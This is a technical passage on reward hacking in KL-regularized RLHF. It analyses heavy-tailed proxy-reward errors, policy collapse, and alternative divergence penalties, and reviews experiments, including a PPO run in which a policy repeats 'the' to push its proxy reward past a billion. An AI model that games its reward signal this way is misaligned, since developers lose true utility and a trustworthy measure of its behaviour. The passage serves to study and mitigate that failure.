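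Angeletti and colleagues also find an exception: the policy never collapses onto a few outputs if enough of them tie for the highest reward. Suppose each of 500 steps independently gets the top score with probability ½. The probability of a perfect total is then 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, and selecting only perfect outputs gives a divergence of 347 nats. With ln N = 1,000, about exp(653) outputs share the top score, and even an extremely small β leaves the policy spread over all of them. The same is true of a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, if many different texts count as correct.

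### How few outputs hold the probability

Below the Gaussian collapse point β_c, the sum of the squared output probabilities has an expected value of

1 − β/β_c

when N is large. This is also the probability that two independent samples from the policy are the same output. Monthus and Garel, in *On the critical weight statistics of the Random Energy Model*, also give the average number of outputs at each probability level, from which we can calculate the last column of the next table.

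| β as a share of β_c | Chance that two samples are identical | Total probability of outputs with more than 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 99.8% |

At half the collapse point, only about six of the 10⁴³⁴ outputs have a probability above 1%.

The Gaussian transition is gradual. At β_c, the expected sum of squares falls to zero as N grows, and for ln N = 1,000 the policy still spreads over roughly exp(35) outputs. With a heavy tail, the transition is sudden. Bouchaud and Mézard show that for Weibull rewards the sum of squares jumps at the collapse point. Just below that point, its expected value is 1 − q, or ½ for the tail exp(−√x), while just above it the policy is still close to the base policy. For Pareto rewards the sum jumps almost to 1, because the gap between the best and second-best rewards is typically comparable to the best reward.

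All this assumes that the rewards of different outputs are independent, although real answers that begin alike often score alike. Monthus and Garel compare the random energy model with a branching tree in which each path's energy is the sum of random energies along its branches. Two paths share the energies of their common beginning, much as two texts can share a prefix. When the branch energies are Gaussian, the collapse temperature and the average sum of squares below it are the same as for independent energies with the same variance. The tree does not represent flaws that many unrelated texts have in common. If a reward model overrates a style of writing, the policy can concentrate on that style and still produce many different answers.

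### True utility at the top output

Once the policy has collapsed, its expected true utility depends on the V of the few highest-scoring outputs. The next table assumes that V is a standard Gaussian, independent of the error, and that ln N = 1,000. When the reward has an error, the V of the top output typically differs from the average shown by about one point.

| Error | Collapse point | Average V of the top output |
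|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 44.7 |
| Gaussian, variance 9 | 0.071 | 14.1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weibull, exponent ½ | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 6 × 10¹⁴¹ | practically 0 |

With Gaussian errors, the average V of the top output is

var V · √( 2 ln N / (var V + var X) ),

which is the earlier formula for the true gain at a KL budget, with ln N in place of the budget. The true gain is var V / β above the collapse point and reaches this value there. Lowering β further adds almost nothing.

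With a heavy-tailed error, the top output ranks first because of its error, and its true utility is like that of a random base answer. In the Weibull case, no value of β produces a substantial true gain. Above the collapse point, β exceeds 1,000, so the gain is below 0.001. Below it, the policy produces a few outputs that are no better than average. The objective had no best policy in an infinite space, where many outcomes were possible, but in this finite space it has a single best policy, whose true gain is almost zero.

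An actual training run would not find that policy, because each of the policy's main outputs has a base probability of exp(−1,000) and, when rewards are independent, the reward of one output gives no information about the reward of another. The policies that training does reach, far from the optimum, could have higher true utility than the optimum.

### Unequal base probabilities

Language models do not give all outputs equal probability. A policy that always produces an output y has a divergence of −ln π₀(y) from the base policy, so this number replaces ln N. If y scores x points above typical answers and the rest of the policy has changed little, y gets most of the probability when β falls below about

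x / ( −ln π₀(y) ).

The β at which an output takes over is the reciprocal of the nats per unit of reward from an earlier section. A 10-token answer with a log-probability of −20 takes over at β = 0.25 if it scores 5 points above typical answers. A 500-token answer with a log-probability of −1,000 would need to score 250 points above them at the same β. Collapse onto one output is therefore more likely with a short or predictable text than with a long and unusual one.

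Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring texts. The best one they found had a base log-probability of −1,339.7, and their figures imply that it scored either 1.9 or 2.6 points above the base average, depending on whether that average is positive or negative. Such a text could hold most of the tilted distribution's probability only at a β below about 0.002.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) applies the same relationship between length and divergence to training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The paper proves that if a policy deviates from the base policy by at least a fixed amount at a constant share of its reasoning tokens, the KL penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. If the reward is at most 1, a collapse of the reasoning that requires 1,000 nats could raise the objective only at a β below 0.001. Always giving the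 same short final answer incurs a much smaller penalty, so the paper's method excludes the final answer from the training signal.

Many outputs with the same flaw can take over together at a much larger β than any one of them could alone. In a simplified model by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the base policy produces one of K bad outputs with total probability ε, and the proxy overrates each by enough to put it γ points above the good output. Half the tilted policy's answers are bad at

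β = γ / ln( (1 − ε)/ε ),

regardless of K. If ε is 0.1% and γ is 2, this value is 0.29. At half that β, 99.9% of the answers are bad. Whether the policy has also collapsed onto a few outputs depends on K.

Correcting the proxy can turn the first problem into the second. Suppose K = 1,000 and experts label sampled outputs, correcting the proxy only on those. According to a theorem in the paper, even 1.9 million labels on samples from the base policy would, with 95% probability, leave at least about a dozen bad outputs uncorrected. A sufficiently small β would then concentrate the policy on them. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose sampling instead from a distribution based on the policy that the uncorrected proxy produces, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. If the optimization is strong enough for the theorem to apply, about 20,000 labels would be enough to correct all the bad outputs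 with the same probability.

### When an error is effectively heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues' definition requires an effectively heavy-tailed error to reach "sufficiently large" values. Statistics offers a standard of comparison for deciding which values are large enough.

*Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky, 2010) studies the sum of n draws from a power-law distribution with infinite variance, cut off at a level m that may rise with n. If n · P(X > m) tends to zero, where P is the probability before the cut-off is applied, the draws almost never reach the cut-off and their sum behaves as if there were no cut-off. If n · P(X > m) tends to infinity, many draws reach the cut-off and the sum becomes approximately Gaussian. The same distribution can therefore act as heavy-tailed in a small sample and light-tailed in a large one. *Effect of truncation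 on large deviations for heavy-tailed random vectors* (2011) finds the same division for unusually large sums. These sums come from a fixed number of large terms when draws rarely reach the cut-off, and behave as they would with light tails when many draws reach it.

In KL-regularized optimization, exp(d) can take the place of n, where d is the policy's divergence in nats, because a policy with that divergence can draw all its answers from a set with base probability exp(−d). If the error X has a maximum of m, a policy needs a divergence of −ln P(X ≥ m) nats to produce the maximum error every time. A policy with a much smaller divergence cannot do this, so the error behaves as if it were heavy-tailed. A policy with a larger divergence can choose among the outputs with maximum error, and the proxy then favours those with the highest true utility.

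The next table applies this to the error with tail 1/x³, capped at 1,000. The maximum has a base probability of one in a billion, which corresponds to 20.7 nats. V is again an independent standard Gaussian, and we treat the space as large enough to never run out of outputs.

| KL budget (nats) | True gain with the limited error | True gain with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 4.5 |
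| 20 | 0.02 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 14.1 |

Up to about 20 nats, almost all of the KL budget goes to raising the error. Beyond that, the error has almost no room to increase, and nearly all the additional divergence improves the true utility. The error therefore behaves as if it were heavy-tailed at a budget of 10 nats and bounded at 100.

The term is therefore usable if a range of rewards and a strength of optimization are specified with it. Within that range, the KL divergence needed per unit of error must keep falling as the error grows, and the optimization must be too weak to reach the top of the range. If the objective penalizes KL divergence instead of capping it, the corresponding test is whether β is above m / (−ln P(X ≥ m)), which is 48 in this example. Above this value, the optimal policy seldom produces the maximum error, but its true gain is below about 0.02.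 Below it, most answers have errors near the maximum, and the true gain is 1/β, as it would be without error.

Sampling base answers can confirm only part of this. A million answers cover about 14 nats of the tail, so they could support a power law over that range but would probably include no error near 1,000. The recovery at large budgets also occurs only if the limit applies to the error alone, not to the total score.

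## Chi-squared, Rényi and other penalties

With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can greatly increase the average error with almost no KL divergence. Other divergences penalize large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. Some keep the proxy reward finite where KL does not, but a finite proxy reward does not guarantee a gain in true reward.

### Reweighting under a general divergence

Let w be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its base probability. An f-divergence is the average of a convex function of this ratio under the base policy:

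D_f(π ‖ π₀) = E₀[f(w)], where f(1) = 0.

KL divergence has f(w) = w ln w. Chi-squared divergence has f(w) = (w − 1)², so it equals the variance of w under the base policy. Birghila and colleagues also list the power divergences, with f(w) = (w^p − 1)/(p − 1) for p above 1, and total variation, with f(w) = |w − 1|.

To find the best policy under a penalty of β · D_f, we maximize E₀[wU − βf(w)] while keeping the average of w at one. This constraint adds a constant k, the same for all answers, and each answer's ratio then satisfies

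U − k = β · f′(w).

If no positive w satisfies the equation, the policy drops the answer. For KL, f′(w) = ln w + 1, and the solution is the exponential tilt. For chi-squared, f′(w) = 2(w − 1), so the ratio is linear in the score above a cutoff t:

w = (U − t)₊ / (2β),

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. For a power divergence, w is proportional to (U − t)₊ raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 3 this is a square root, and as p grows the weight approaches a step that treats all answers above the cutoff alike.

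Rényi divergence of order p is ln E₀[w^p] / (p − 1). It approaches KL as p falls to 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at p = 2, and becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio as p goes to infinity. Since it increases with the power divergence of the same order, a budget on one is equivalent to a budget on the other. Zhang and colleagues derive the truncated power for a Rényi budget in their Lemma 5.1.

The earlier three-answer example shows how much the form of the weight can matter. Answer A is mediocre, B is good, and an error inflates the score of the useless answer C.

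| Penalty | A | B | C | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.89 (the best value) | 34% | 32% | 34% | 0.64 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.11 | 0% | 82% | 18% | 1.64 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.06 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 1.50 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The exponential weight favours C so strongly that no KL penalty gives a true utility above 0.64. The linear weight drops A while C is still rare. But once the cutoff reaches B's score, only C is left.

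### What a budget requires of the reward

A budget keeps the expected proxy reward finite only if f grows fast enough for the tail of U. For power divergences, Hölder's inequality gives

E₀[wU] ≤ (E₀[w^p])^(1/p) · (E₀[|U|^q])^(1/q), where q = p/(p − 1).

The first factor is finite under any budget, so a finite moment of order q is enough to bound the expected proxy reward. Only large positive rewards matter for this condition. If their moment of order q is infinite, the expected proxy reward can rise without limit even under a tiny budget.

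| Divergence | Growth of f(w) for large w | What a budget requires for a finite proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | w | an upper limit on U |
| KL | w ln w | E₀[exp(sU)] finite for some s > 0 |
| Power, p = 1.5 | w^1.5 | finite third moment |
| Chi-squared | w² | finite variance |
| Power, general p | w^p | finite moment of order p/(p − 1) |
| Cap on the ratio | no w above C permitted | finite mean |

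Total variation constrains a policy less than KL does. Within a total variation budget, a policy can move a fixed share of its probability to answers with arbitrarily high scores, so the proxy reward has no upper limit even if it is Gaussian.

Lognormal and Weibull rewards have finite moments of every order, so any power divergence with p above 1 is enough for them. A tail of 1/x³ requires p above 1.5, and a tail of 1/x^1.5, which has infinite variance, requires p above 3. If the mean is infinite, even a cap on the ratio fails.

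For the error with tail 1/x³, the construction behind Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues raised the average by about 15 points at every threshold in the next table.

| Threshold | New probability above it | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 18.4 | 100 million |

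Moving to rarer and larger errors reduces the KL divergence but increases the other two. A result of Birghila and colleagues implies that, for large x, a policy with a chi-squared budget of c can produce errors above x with a probability of at most about √(c · P(X > x)). At c = 1, errors above one million can appear in about one answer in a billion, whereas a KL budget of one nat allows them in about 2.7% of answers.

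In Theorem 5.2, Zhang and colleagues bound the rise in proxy reward under a Rényi budget. They assume the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, for some positive K and θ. The bound grows like the budget to the power 1/θ, so for θ = ½ it grows with the square of the budget. The assumption excludes lognormal and Pareto rewards, although Hölder's inequality still gives a finite limit for them if the required moment exists. The theorem's bound is also loose for small budgets. At order 2 and θ = ½, it is at least 8.9 times the reward's scale even when the divergence is zero.

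Their proof uses a divergence between KL and the power divergences, with f growing like w · (ln w)^(1/θ). *What's in a ball?* builds similar divergences because it finds power divergences too strict for risk analysis. For example, a chi-squared ball around a lognormal model contains no power-law model. In RLHF this strictness is useful because it limits how often a policy can produce extreme errors.

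### True gain under a chi-squared budget

Suppose that the budget c is small enough for the cutoff to exclude almost no answers. The ratio is then w = 1 + √c · (U − E₀[U]) / sd(U), where sd is the standard deviation under the base policy. The proxy reward rises by sd(U) · √c. The true gain is the covariance of V and w, which for an independent error is

true gain = ( var V / sd(U) ) · √c.

This holds for any error with finite variance, however heavy its tail. Without independence, the true gain is √c · sd(V) times the correlation between U and V, so a small budget improves true utility whenever this correlation is positive.

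For larger budgets, the cutoff matters. If V is Gaussian and independent of the error, integration by parts gives

true gain = var V / (average excess of U above the cutoff).

The average excess was used earlier to estimate the critical penalty coefficient for exponential tails. For a Gaussian error, it shrinks as the cutoff rises, so the true gain keeps growing. For an exponential error with rate r, it approaches 1/r, so the true gain has the same ceiling as before, r · var V. For a heavy-tailed error, it grows, and the true gain falls to zero.

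In the next table, the error has tail 1/x³ and V is standard Gaussian. The last column instead uses a Gaussian error with the same variance, at the same chi-squared divergence.

| Cutoff t | Chi-squared divergence | Rise in proxy reward | True gain | True gain, Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.66 | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
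| 2 | 8.4 | 3.13 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 43 | 5.67 | 1.01 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 390 | 12.6 | 0.47 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 3,800 | 28.1 | 0.21 | 2.87 |
| 100 | 4.0 million | 298 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

The proxy reward is finite in every row, yet the true gain peaks at about 1.1 and then disappears.

Under the conditions of Theorem 5, the result on selecting answers above a threshold, the true gain also vanishes for non-Gaussian utilities. The weight (U − t)₊ is the integral of 1[U > u] over all u above t, so the policy, like the capped tilt, is a mixture of threshold selections. Their thresholds are all above t and rise with it. The same decomposition works for any weight that increases with the score. When the error is independent, selection above a threshold never lowers the average V, so none of these penalties can make the true gain negative.

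### A cap on the probability ratio

A stricter rule forbids the policy from making any answer more than C times as likely as it was under the base policy. *What's in a ball?* notes that the best policy under this rule multiplies the probability of every answer scoring above a threshold by C and drops the rest. The policy then samples from the highest-scoring 1/C of base answers.

This is the threshold selection of Theorem 5, so the theorem's results apply here. With the same error and utility as in the table, a cap of 1.5 gives a true gain of 0.53, a cap of 3.3 gives 0.99 and a cap of about 10 gives 1.28. A cap of 940 gives only 0.31, and a cap of one million gives 0.03.

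A cap also limits harm without any assumption about the error. If a loss is never negative, its average under the new policy is at most C times its average under the base policy.

### Budgets and penalties

A divergence that works as a budget may fail as a penalty. Consider again the policy that samples only from base answers with U above t. Every answer it produces has the same ratio, 1/P(U > t), so its Rényi divergence is −ln P(U > t) at every order. Under a Rényi penalty, the objective is therefore at least

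t + β · ln P(U > t).

For a heavy-tailed reward, this quantity has no upper limit for any order or any β. With a tail of 1/x³ and β = 10, it is about 793 at t = 1,000 and nearly one million at t = 1,000,000. Theorem 5.2 of Zhang and colleagues guarantees a finite reward at a fixed Rényi divergence, but a penalized policy can still let that divergence grow.

The logarithm in the Rényi divergence causes this failure. At t = 1,000, the policy has a Rényi divergence of 20.7 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about a billion. With β = 1, the Rényi penalty is much smaller than the reward gained, while the chi-squared penalty is far larger.

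With a penalty on the chi-squared divergence itself, an optimal policy exists for every β if U has finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy reward rises by at most sd(U) · √χ², so after subtracting β · χ², the objective rises by at most var U / (4β).

The true gain of that policy still vanishes as β falls to zero. The cutoff t and the coefficient β satisfy β = ½ · E₀[(U − t)₊]. In the last table, the true gain peaks near β = 0.1 and is down to 0.21 at β = 0.0026. The chi-squared penalty does give a unique optimum, whereas under a KL penalty with the same error, no optimal policy existed and the true gain depended on the path of training.

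A third version penalizes the square root of the chi-squared divergence, with a coefficient λ. If λ is at least sd(U), the rise in reward never exceeds the penalty, so the base policy is optimal. If λ is smaller, some other policy scores higher than the base policy, but the objective is still bounded for every positive λ if the variance is finite. The proof splits the reward at a high level K. Rewards below K add at most a constant. Rewards above K add at most √(1 + χ²) times a factor that shrinks to zero as K rises, so this factor is below λ when K is large enough.

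### A guarantee based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive the square-root penalty from a lower bound on the true gain. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 under the base policy, and they define reward hacking as optimization that leaves the true reward below the base policy's. In one of their examples, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow until a policy learns to raise it by blocking highway on-ramps.

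Their Theorem 5.1 applies to every policy that uses only outputs the base policy can produce:

true gain / sd(V) ≥ (1/r) · ( rise in proxy reward / sd(U) − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ).

The proof standardizes both rewards. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward then has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a policy can raise the average of this part by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), so any further rise in the proxy must come from the true reward. This gives a lower bound on the true reward, and maximizing that bound means maximizing the proxy reward minus λ · √χ², with λ = sd(U) · √(1 − r²).

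If the error is independent of the utility, this λ is the standard deviation of the error. For the error with tail 1/x³ and a standard Gaussian V, λ is 0.87. The best policy then has a chi-squared divergence of about 5.9 and raises the proxy reward by 2.74. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63, and the actual gain is 1.06. The recommended coefficient thus puts the policy close to the peak in the earlier table.

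The theorem holds without independence or a light tail, so it applies more widely than the guarantees for KL. But developers need to estimate r and sd(U), which requires true rewards for some answers from the base policy. When the error is heavy-tailed, estimates of its variance converge slowly, because much of the variance comes from rare errors that a sample may miss.

The bound may also guarantee no improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. For every such r, there are also problems where maximizing the bound leads to the best possible true reward. In the first kind of problem, the method still prevents reward hacking, but only by choosing the base policy or another policy with a bound of zero.

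Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for chi-squared from the accuracy of the reward model. A model trained on base answers can have a small mean squared error on those answers. Cauchy–Schwarz then limits its average absolute error under a new policy to

√( E₀[X²] · (1 + χ²) ).

If the root mean squared error is 0.1 under the base policy, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 8 from it has an average error of at most 0.3. KL divergence gives no such limit. In the construction above, the root mean squared error was only 1.7, but 0.15 nats of KL divergence were enough to raise the average error by 15 points. Huang and colleagues build a chi-squared penalty into a method similar to direct preference optimization. Laidlaw and colleagues, who use online reinforcement learning instead, describe that work as primarily theoretical.

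### Comparisons in five environments

In a task with many steps, a penalty can apply to the actions a policy chooses in each state or to the distribution of states and actions it visits, called its occupancy measure. Theorem 5.1 concerns the occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no f-divergence between action distributions can give a similar guarantee in general, because small changes in actions can lead to very different states. In their simulation of blood glucose control, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy pushed glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

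The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs, for the best coefficient of each type.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
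| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Each of the penalties prevented most of the damage. In the glucose task, the improvement came almost entirely from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, and KL and chi-squared differed little. Chi-squared had a clear advantage only in the gridworld, a toy problem in which a robot waters tomatoes. In RLHF, where a larger reward model served as the true reward, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 points, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. In the pandemic task, KL did better than chi-squared when the penalty applied only to visited states, scoring −10.24 against −10.68.

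These results also use the true reward to choose each coefficient, which developers could not do in practice. The paper's finding that chi-squared works well over a wider range of coefficients may therefore matter more than the differences between the best scores.

### Changing the reward or the permitted outputs

Two other methods, envelope sampling and a ratio cap, do not change the penalty's growth rate. Envelope sampling, Dandapanthula and colleagues' method for choosing which outputs experts should label, keeps the KL penalty and the exponential tilt but corrects the reward before optimization, so the final policy has a different target. Their bound on the remaining loss multiplies the variance of the uncorrected error under the labelling distribution by the largest probability ratio between any relevant tilt and that distribution. Choosing where to collect labels can reduce this ratio.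 A ratio cap limits how far the policy moves from its base.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalizes only answers containing tokens that the reward model's training data do not support. In its tests, the proxy agreed with a stronger reward model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported answers and 58.1% of comparisons between unsupported ones. The method removes errors caused by unfamiliar text, but the policy can still increase a supported answer's probability by any factor, so the method does not limit the effect of a heavy-tailed error among supported answers.

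### The costs of a stronger penalty

When errors are light-tailed, the true gain grows more slowly as β falls under a chi-squared penalty than under a KL penalty. For a standard Gaussian V with no error, the true gain under a KL penalty is 1/β, so lowering β by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the gain by 1,000. Under a chi-squared penalty, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.0002 raises the true gain only from 1.25 to 3.5.

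The resulting policies are nearly as efficient in KL divergence as exponential tilts. A true gain of 4 requires at least 8 nats, and the best chi-squared policy achieves it with at most 9.1. That policy's chi-squared divergence is about 9,000, while that of the exponential tilt with the same gain is 8.9 million. A developer who switches penalties therefore needs to choose the coefficient on a very different scale.

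Chi-squared divergence also grows rapidly with the length of an answer. If a policy changes each token's distribution independently, the values of 1 + χ² multiply across tokens. A chi-squared divergence of 0.1 at each of 500 tokens produces about 5 × 10²⁰ for the whole answer, whereas the KL divergence is at most 48 nats. Harmless changes can also incur a large chi-squared penalty. If the base policy opens one answer in a thousand with a particular greeting and the new policy always does so, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 999.

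Estimation is harder for the same reason. To estimate KL divergence, training code averages the log ratio over sampled answers. For chi-squared, it must average the ratio itself, and a few answers with huge ratios can dominate the result. For the exponential tilt with a true gain of 4, the log ratio has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, so 100 samples estimate the KL divergence to within about 0.4 nats. Estimating the chi-squared divergence to within 10% would take about 900 million samples. A smaller sample would usually give too low a value, making the policy appear closer to the base policy than it is.

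Penalties on occupancy add another source of error, because no simple formula gives the probability that a policy visits a state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output as an estimate of the log ratio. The chi-squared penalty exponentiates this estimate, so an error of 2 in the log ratio changes the penalty on that state and action by a factor of about 7.

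## Measurements and training runs on language models

The scores of ordinary reward models mostly look light-tailed in the samples researchers have examined. Researchers have therefore changed the reward to create a heavy tail and see how it affects training.

### Sampling the scores of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two reward models: an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens sampled from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, each starting with five random tokens.

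| Texts | Reward model | Distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Pythia 1.4B | roughly normal |
| Random tokens | Starling 7B-alpha | ambiguous: slight right skew, heavier tail than a normal distribution |
| Llama 7B-chat outputs | Starling 7B-alpha | roughly normal, with a left skew |

Kwa and colleagues give the most weight to the last row, because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. They conclude that Starling is probably light-tailed for the purposes of their theorems.

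A sample of 16,000 texts provides little information about scores rarer than one in 16,000, which is 9.7 nats into the tail. The texts were also not responses to a prompt, so the sample mixes many contexts, while the theory concerns responses to a single prompt. The measurements are of the score U rather than the error, and a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it.

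One of the tests was the Hill estimator, which takes all scores above a threshold and averages ln(score/threshold). For a tail that falls like 1/x^a, this average settles near 1/a as the threshold rises. For the Llama texts, the average did not settle. For Starling on random tokens, it was about 0.20 over part of the range of thresholds and fluctuated elsewhere. A value of 0.20 would match a tail of 1/x⁵.

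A Hill estimate that never levels off as the threshold rises is evidence against a power law, but not against every heavy tail. For the Weibull error with tail exp(−√x), the estimate falls from 0.34 at a threshold of 25 to 0.18 at a threshold of 100. The estimate also depends on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary under Bradley–Terry. If the tail is 1/x³, adding 10 to every score lowers the estimate for the top 0.1% of scores from 0.33 to 0.19. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) warns that a low threshold biases the estimate by including scores from the body of the distribution, where no power law holds.

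*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes another common method, which fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. The distribution's shape parameter ξ is positive for a power-law tail, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a bounded one. With n scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, so using the top 1% of 16,000 texts would give a standard error of about 0.08 if ξ is near zero. Even an exact value of ξ might not show whether the error has finite exponential moments, which is what matters under a KL penalty. Lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull errors have none, but their limiting ξ is also zero.

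Two checks on newer reward models have given similar results, though neither covers the far tail. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model's scores for a small Llama model's answers to competition mathematics questions. In nine further cases chosen to test an earlier finding, a Gaussian fitted the top 20% of scores well, although the rest of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks. *BEACON* (2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal, except on occasional questions where a few answers scored far below the others. Optimization makes such answers rarer, so these low outliers are not a problem here.

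### The best sequence found

Because sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, Kwa and colleagues also ran the search for high-scoring texts mentioned earlier. The best text had a reward of 2.2377 from Starling and a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama 7B-chat. The text was 133 tokens long, so its log-probability averaged about −10.1 per token, almost as low as the −10.4 that a uniform choice among Llama's 32,000 tokens would give.

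They then considered a policy that produces this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its KL divergence is approximately

0.01 · ( ln 0.01 + 1,339.70 ) = 13.35 nats.

The paper prints a minus sign before 1,339.70, but its result of 13.35 requires a plus. Similarly, the expression in the reward calculation, 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.019, but the printed result is 0.0257. That result is correct if the base policy's average reward is −0.3329.

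With either figure, the policy gains almost nothing for its divergence of 13.35 nats. A policy with the same divergence could draw all its answers from the top one in 630,000 of the base model's answers, which average 4.9 standard deviations above the mean if the scores are Gaussian.

The calculation applies to a single text. Theorem 3, which extends the heavy-tail result to language models, requires only that texts with extreme scores have enough combined base probability, and a search for individual texts does not measure that total. The low score is therefore more informative than the low probability, because even a policy that always produced such texts would gain at most 2.6 points. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher rewards.

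### Training with an artificial error

In response to reviewers, Kwa and colleagues added a training run with a deliberately heavy-tailed error. They trained Pythia 1B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward model supplied the true utility, and the error depended on how many times the word "the" appeared in an answer. The training code adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near 0.5.

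Midway through training, the answers were still reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later answers used it a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The 256-token limit on answers capped the error, but the cap was too high to give any protection.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate the outcome with sample texts but do not report the final true utility or divergence. The run therefore shows a policy exploiting a heavy-tailed error despite a KL target, but it does not show whether the true gain vanished at a small divergence, as in Corollary 1. They caution that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

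### Raising the reward to a power

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments, published in April 2026 and revised in August. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to follow instructions. They then trained a proxy reward model with 0.5 billion parameters on human preference data and optimized the language model against it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. They scored the results with a stronger reward model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which they did not use in training.

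Zhang and colleagues consider the proxy's ordinary scores approximately light-tailed. To create a heavy tail, they standardized each score and raised its absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. They also used power 1, which leaves the standardized score unchanged. If the original score is Gaussian, the eighth power has a heavy tail that falls roughly like exp(−x^(1/4)/2).

| Power | 0.5 becomes | 2 becomes | 3 becomes | Standard deviation, if the original score is standard Gaussian |
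|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 64 | 729 | 102 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 256 | 6,561 | 1,424 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 25,588 |

The training runs used KL penalties and Rényi penalties of every whole order from 2 to 10, and lasted up to 1,500 steps. The policy was tested on 128 held-out prompts every ten steps.

With a KL penalty and a power of 6 or more, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the judged reward rose and then collapsed. With the higher orders, the judged reward typically rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher orders penalizing large probability ratios more heavily.

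In a further test, the policy exploited flaws in a reward model directly. A separate model's score also rose and then fell under KL, but levelled off under orders 2 and 4.

### Other explanations for the difference

Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, but a Rényi divergence grows with its order, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty. When a policy shifts a Gaussian reward by tilting, its Rényi divergence of order 10 is ten times its KL divergence, so order 10 with β = 1 penalizes it exactly as much as KL with β = 10. A KL run with a larger β might therefore have levelled off too. Separating the effect of the penalty's form from the effect of its strength would require a comparison across several values of β.

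The power also changes the scale of the reward. According to the table, the eighth power multiplies the standard deviation of a Gaussian score by 1,424, so a penalty with β = 1 becomes weaker relative to the reward by the same factor. The experiments do not include a control that multiplies the original score by 1,424, which would weaken the penalty equally without changing the class of the tail.

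GRPO may reduce this problem but create another. It usually divides the rewards for each prompt's group of answers by their standard deviation, which removes most of the difference in scale. But with four answers per prompt, as in these runs, no standardized reward can exceed about 1.7, however extreme the original. If the runs standardized rewards this way, a single huge reward could not dominate an update through its size alone, and the power would mainly concentrate each group's signal on the answer with the most extreme score.

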